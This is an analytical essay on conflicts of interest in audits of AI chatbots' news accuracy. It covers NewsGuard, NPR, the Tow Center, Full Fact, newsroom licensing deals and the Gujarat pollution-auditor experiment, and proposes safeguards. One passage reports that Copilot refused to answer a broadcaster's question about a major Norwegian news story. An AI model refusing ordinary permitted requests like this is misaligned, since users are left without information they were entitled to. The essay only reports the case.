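NewsGuard sells to AI companies and also audits their chatbots, which gives it two conflicting interests. Frequent failures show that AI companies need its product, but a bad score for one named company could lose NewsGuard a sale. Some of its audit prompts assume a false claim is true, and others imitate people who want to spread it. NewsGuard normally reports only the combined result for all the chatbots. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the prompts as realistic and says that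 naming the worst chatbot would distract from an industry-wide problem. Both arguments are reasonable, but the prompts and the combined reporting would also suit a company that wanted to show a large problem without offending any one customer. The FAQ doesn't mention what NewsGuard sells to AI companies.

NPR's involvement helped with this. Two NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread. One was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR then put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines, and it did name individual products. For example, Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it.

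The chatbots failed to challenge the false narrative in 12 of 180 answers (7%). The search engines failed on 18 of 120 result pages (15%). NPR counted a page as a failure if its relevant links offered only false information. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links, and Bing's failed on most of the questions for which they appeared. This poor result for Microsoft suggests that NewsGuard didn't choose the test to please the company.

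An auditor deserves more trust when it publishes results that don't suit it, and this result is also awkward for news publishers, who have often argued that chatbots are unreliable. NPR had taken part in the EBU study, yet it reported in its headline that the chatbots "did surprisingly well".

The 7% failure rate still depends on how the answers were scored. The chatbots clearly debunked the false narrative only about three-quarters of the time, so roughly one answer in six neither debunked the claim nor failed outright. If NPR had counted those as failures, it could have reported a failure rate of about 25% from the same answers. Google complained that the questions were "rare" and that many answers marked as failures contained useful context and links. Google has an obvious interest too, but it is right that 30 questions about propaganda can't show how a chatbot handles ordinary news.

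### The Tow Center and Full Fact

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism sells no news to AI companies, and it says the Tow Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation funded its report on platforms and publishers. But the center is sympathetic to publishers. When SPUR launched, a column in the Columbia Journalism Review (2026) called it a step "in what could be a positive direction" and argued that journalism needed more protection from technology companies.

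That sympathy could hardly have affected the scoring in the 2025 citation test, because the researchers picked the articles at random and two people with opposite views of OpenAI would nearly always agree on whether a link works. The researchers also let readers download the data.

The researchers had more freedom in designing the test. They picked the excerpts by hand and chose a task that few people give a chatbot. The test was a fair measure of citation, but the subtitle in CJR, which called the tools "all bad at citing news", drew a broad conclusion from one unusual kind of question.

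Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For the first report, its staff scored the repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The five criteria were factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. An appendix lists the questions and the answers that Full Fact considers correct.

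Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old policies or figures as current. Several gave one answer for the whole UK when the rules differed between its four nations, an error that a reader in England might never notice.

Asking a chatbot the same questions every day is a good way to test its consistency, but it adds little information about overall accuracy. Repeating 22 questions daily for 70 days would produce 1,540 answers from each chatbot. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, they would measure the chatbot's overall accuracy about as precisely as 43 answers to unrelated questions.

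Full Fact has interests of its own. It argues that no independent public-interest mechanism exists for evaluating chatbots, and it is now building one. Full Fact (2026) also describes its work on AI tools. Meta has paid the charity to check Facebook posts, Google has given it grants, and both companies make chatbots. These ties seem less troubling than a contract that depends on how a publisher's articles appear in answers. The strongest protection is that anyone can look up the 22 questions and dispute Full Fact's answers.

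### Do newsrooms with deals go easier on AI companies?

Most reporting on AI companies' mistakes comes from newsrooms rather than formal audits. If licensing deals made those newsrooms less critical, the public would learn about fewer errors. No systematic study appears to have tested whether the deals have this effect.

Anecdotes suggest that a licensing deal doesn't necessarily silence a publisher's journalists. Journalists at The Atlantic and Vox criticised their own employers' deals with OpenAI in print, according to GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI*. But these cases are weak evidence about less visible choices, such as whether an editor assigns a reporter to spend a month testing ChatGPT. The journalists were also criticising the deals rather than the product, and they may be unusually willing to annoy their employers.

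Some newsrooms depend on AI companies for more than licence fees. OpenAI agreed to fund new Axios newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville as part of their partnership. Columbia Journalism Review's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* reports that OpenAI promised the American Journalism Project, which supports local newsrooms, $5 million in cash and up to $5 million in credits for its technology. The project used the partnership to give 13 newsrooms between $25,000 and $200,000 each. In July 2026, Axios reported on further funding in *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, so an outlet that OpenAI supports was covering OpenAI's support for other outlets. Losing such a grant could hurt a small newsroom much more than losing one of its contracts would hurt News Corp.

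Newsrooms can also receive money from AI companies' critics. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* describes the Tarbell fellowship, which pays for reporters on AI and has received money from organisations worried about the technology, including the Future of Life Institute. After OpenAI complained, a news organisation added a disclosure to a story it had already published. Semafor has an interest too, since Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, has funded a project there.

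Vox and Axios have both disclosed their companies' agreements with OpenAI in notes on stories about it. These notes are useful but limited. They don't give the size of the payment, and a story about Google's mistakes might not carry one, even though OpenAI's partners could benefit from that story. An AI assistant that summarises a story may also leave the note out. Nor can these notes help readers when an editor decides not to run a story.

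Researchers could test whether licensing deals change coverage by starting with a fixed list of events, such as lawsuits, outages and published error rates at several AI companies. They would record which newsrooms covered each event and whether each had signed a deal by then. The fixed list would show which stories a newsroom ignored. If newsrooms that signed with OpenAI began to skip its failures but kept covering Google's, and newsrooms without deals kept covering both, the contracts would be a likely cause.

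### Paying pollution auditors differently

The best evidence on auditors' conflicts of interest comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Certain polluting plants there had to submit yearly audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. On average, plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), less than a proper set of measurements would usually cost. The researchers infer that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

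They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system:

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors expected | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |
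| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Independent engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places soon after the auditors, to find the false reports. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the colleges found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

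Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly at the reformed plants, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. The reformed plants also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the biggest reductions at the dirtiest plants. But the researchers introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

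The closest parallel to the Gujarat auditors would be an evaluator that an AI company chooses and pays to test its assistant. OpenAI, by contrast, pays the Financial Times for journalism, not for an audit, and can't make the newspaper certify that ChatGPT is accurate. A licensed publisher may therefore have less incentive to please the company than a paid auditor does, or it may have more, because a licence is worth far more than an audit fee. The Gujarat experiment also didn't test auditors who gain from finding faults, such as those suing the company they audit.

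Pollution is also easier to measure than the accuracy of a news answer. A college with the right equipment can show that an auditor's number was wrong, but two careful journalists may disagree about whether missing context makes an answer misleading. Paying journalists for agreeing with a second panel might teach them to guess what the panel will think. The payments would work better for things like links, numbers and quotations, where there is a right answer.

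Finally, Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and in the year before the study it disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of the plants that later submitted audits. No regulator has similar power over an AI company whose assistant misreports the news. Better incentives for auditors might therefore make audits of assistants more honest without making the assistants more accurate, unless the published results worried users or advertisers.

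### What publishers can see

Publishers know things about their articles that outsiders would struggle to find out. When Radio France asked Gemini about a gesture by Elon Musk, Gemini quoted a comedy segment from the station as serious reporting. The journalist who scored the answer knew the programme was satire, and the station's transcript showed that Gemini had also altered the quotation. An outside checker might have found the words online and concluded that Gemini had a source.

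A local newsroom can also recognise when something important is missing from an AI's answers. Copilot refused to answer a question from the Norwegian broadcaster NRK about the Frosta case, in which patients in a small town accused a doctor of abuse. NRK knew that this was one of the country's biggest stories of the past year, whereas someone testing Copilot from London might never have thought to ask about it.

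Publishers also have the full text of paywalled articles and a record of every correction. If the *Courier* corrects a figure from 14 schools to 12 at 3:10 p.m., it can ask each assistant the same question every hour until the answer changes, then report the delay in hours. That measurement leaves little room for bias. A publisher with a direct feed could also show that it delivered the correction and that the assistant kept repeating the old number.

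Publishers also have a reason to check AI answers. In research that the EBU report cites, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. Other organisations may not want to spend the time, since some journalists in the study suggested that checking a single answer thoroughly could take several hours.

Excluding publishers would therefore make audits less informative. It would be better to use what they know but give them less control over the score and what gets published.

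### Safeguards that would make a difference

Raters shouldn't know which assistant wrote an answer, and some of them shouldn't work for the publisher whose work it covers. The EBU study could have done this fairly easily. Of its 23 sets of ratings, 14 were in languages that at least two broadcasters shared, so Belgian and Dutch journalists, for example, could have scored answers about each other's work. If the Belgians found more problems in answers about their own work, the cause might be bias or better knowledge. Asking them to quote the passage that proved each error would help a third person decide which.

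Public broadcasters share many interests, however, so exchanging answers among them isn't enough. MJRC's *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics* used experts in 15 countries to score chatbots for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone. But outside experts have opinions too, especially about tone, and an academic centre can agree with publishers even if it has nothing to sell. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), which published Bridgman and Owen's Canadian audit, accuses AI companies of making substitutes for the journalism they take in "at scale".

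Gujarat's repeat measurements would transfer well if the second panel scored saved copies of the answers. For a study as large as the EBU's, 20% would be about 540 answers. Suppose publishers' journalists found significant problems in 45% of them and outsiders in 35%. The estimate for the full study would then be

corrected rate = publishers' rate − average difference in the rechecked answers

or 35%, if the publishers' rate for all the answers was also 45%. If the two panels disagreed on a fifth of the answers, the true difference would probably be between 6 and 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal serious exaggeration. As in Gujarat, the second panel should have no chance of winning the first panel's work.

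Auditors who test breaking news can't choose their questions in advance, but they can set the rule for choosing them. For example, an auditor might commit to using ten random articles from each publisher every Monday, and give this rule, the scoring instructions and a publication date to an outside organisation before starting. That organisation could then tell if the auditor released only the worst month's results. Full Fact's promise of a series of reports over the next year gives some of the same protection, because people would notice if one never appeared. Publishing the questions lets AI companies correct those particular answers, so an auditor should keep some questions secret until a later round.

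Published data should include the chatbots' answers, the links and the text of the cited pages at the time. NewsGuard says chatbots change too quickly for anyone to repeat an old test exactly, so it has given researchers newer false narratives and prompts on request. Researchers can use these to look for the same weaknesses, but they would need the original answers to check whether NewsGuard scored them correctly. The ODI, a British data institute, has built a dataset of more than 22,000 questions and answers from UK government web pages and used it to test 11 models. Copyright makes news harder to share, but publishers have an advantage because they can release their own articles.

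Every audit should also say whether the auditor is selling to, suing or negotiating with the companies it tests. Outsiders can partly check these statements against the Tow Center's public tracker of deals and lawsuits, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Who wins, who sues, who pays the price*. Negotiations are the hardest to disclose because both sides usually want to keep them secret. An auditor could instead promise to disclose any talks once they end, but by then its findings may already have influenced the price of a licensing deal.

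Pooled funding would allow auditors to criticise a company without losing that company's money. If each of the 2,709 answers in the EBU study took two hours to check at $50 an hour, the audit would cost about $270,000, or $325,000 with a fifth of the answers checked again. That is less than 1% of the $50 million a year that Meta may pay News Corp. AI companies and publishers could both contribute, as long as neither could choose the auditor, delay the report or withdraw its money after a bad result. Publishers would still have a separate interest in their own licences, so they should supply articles and expertise but not make the final decisions.

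The most convincing replication would involve publishers with opposite interests. One that is suing OpenAI and another that licenses to it could score the same saved ChatGPT answers without seeing each other's scores. If both found that 20% of the answers misreported the news, neither the lawsuit nor the licence would explain the result well. Where they disagreed, anyone could compare the answer with the article and decide who was right.
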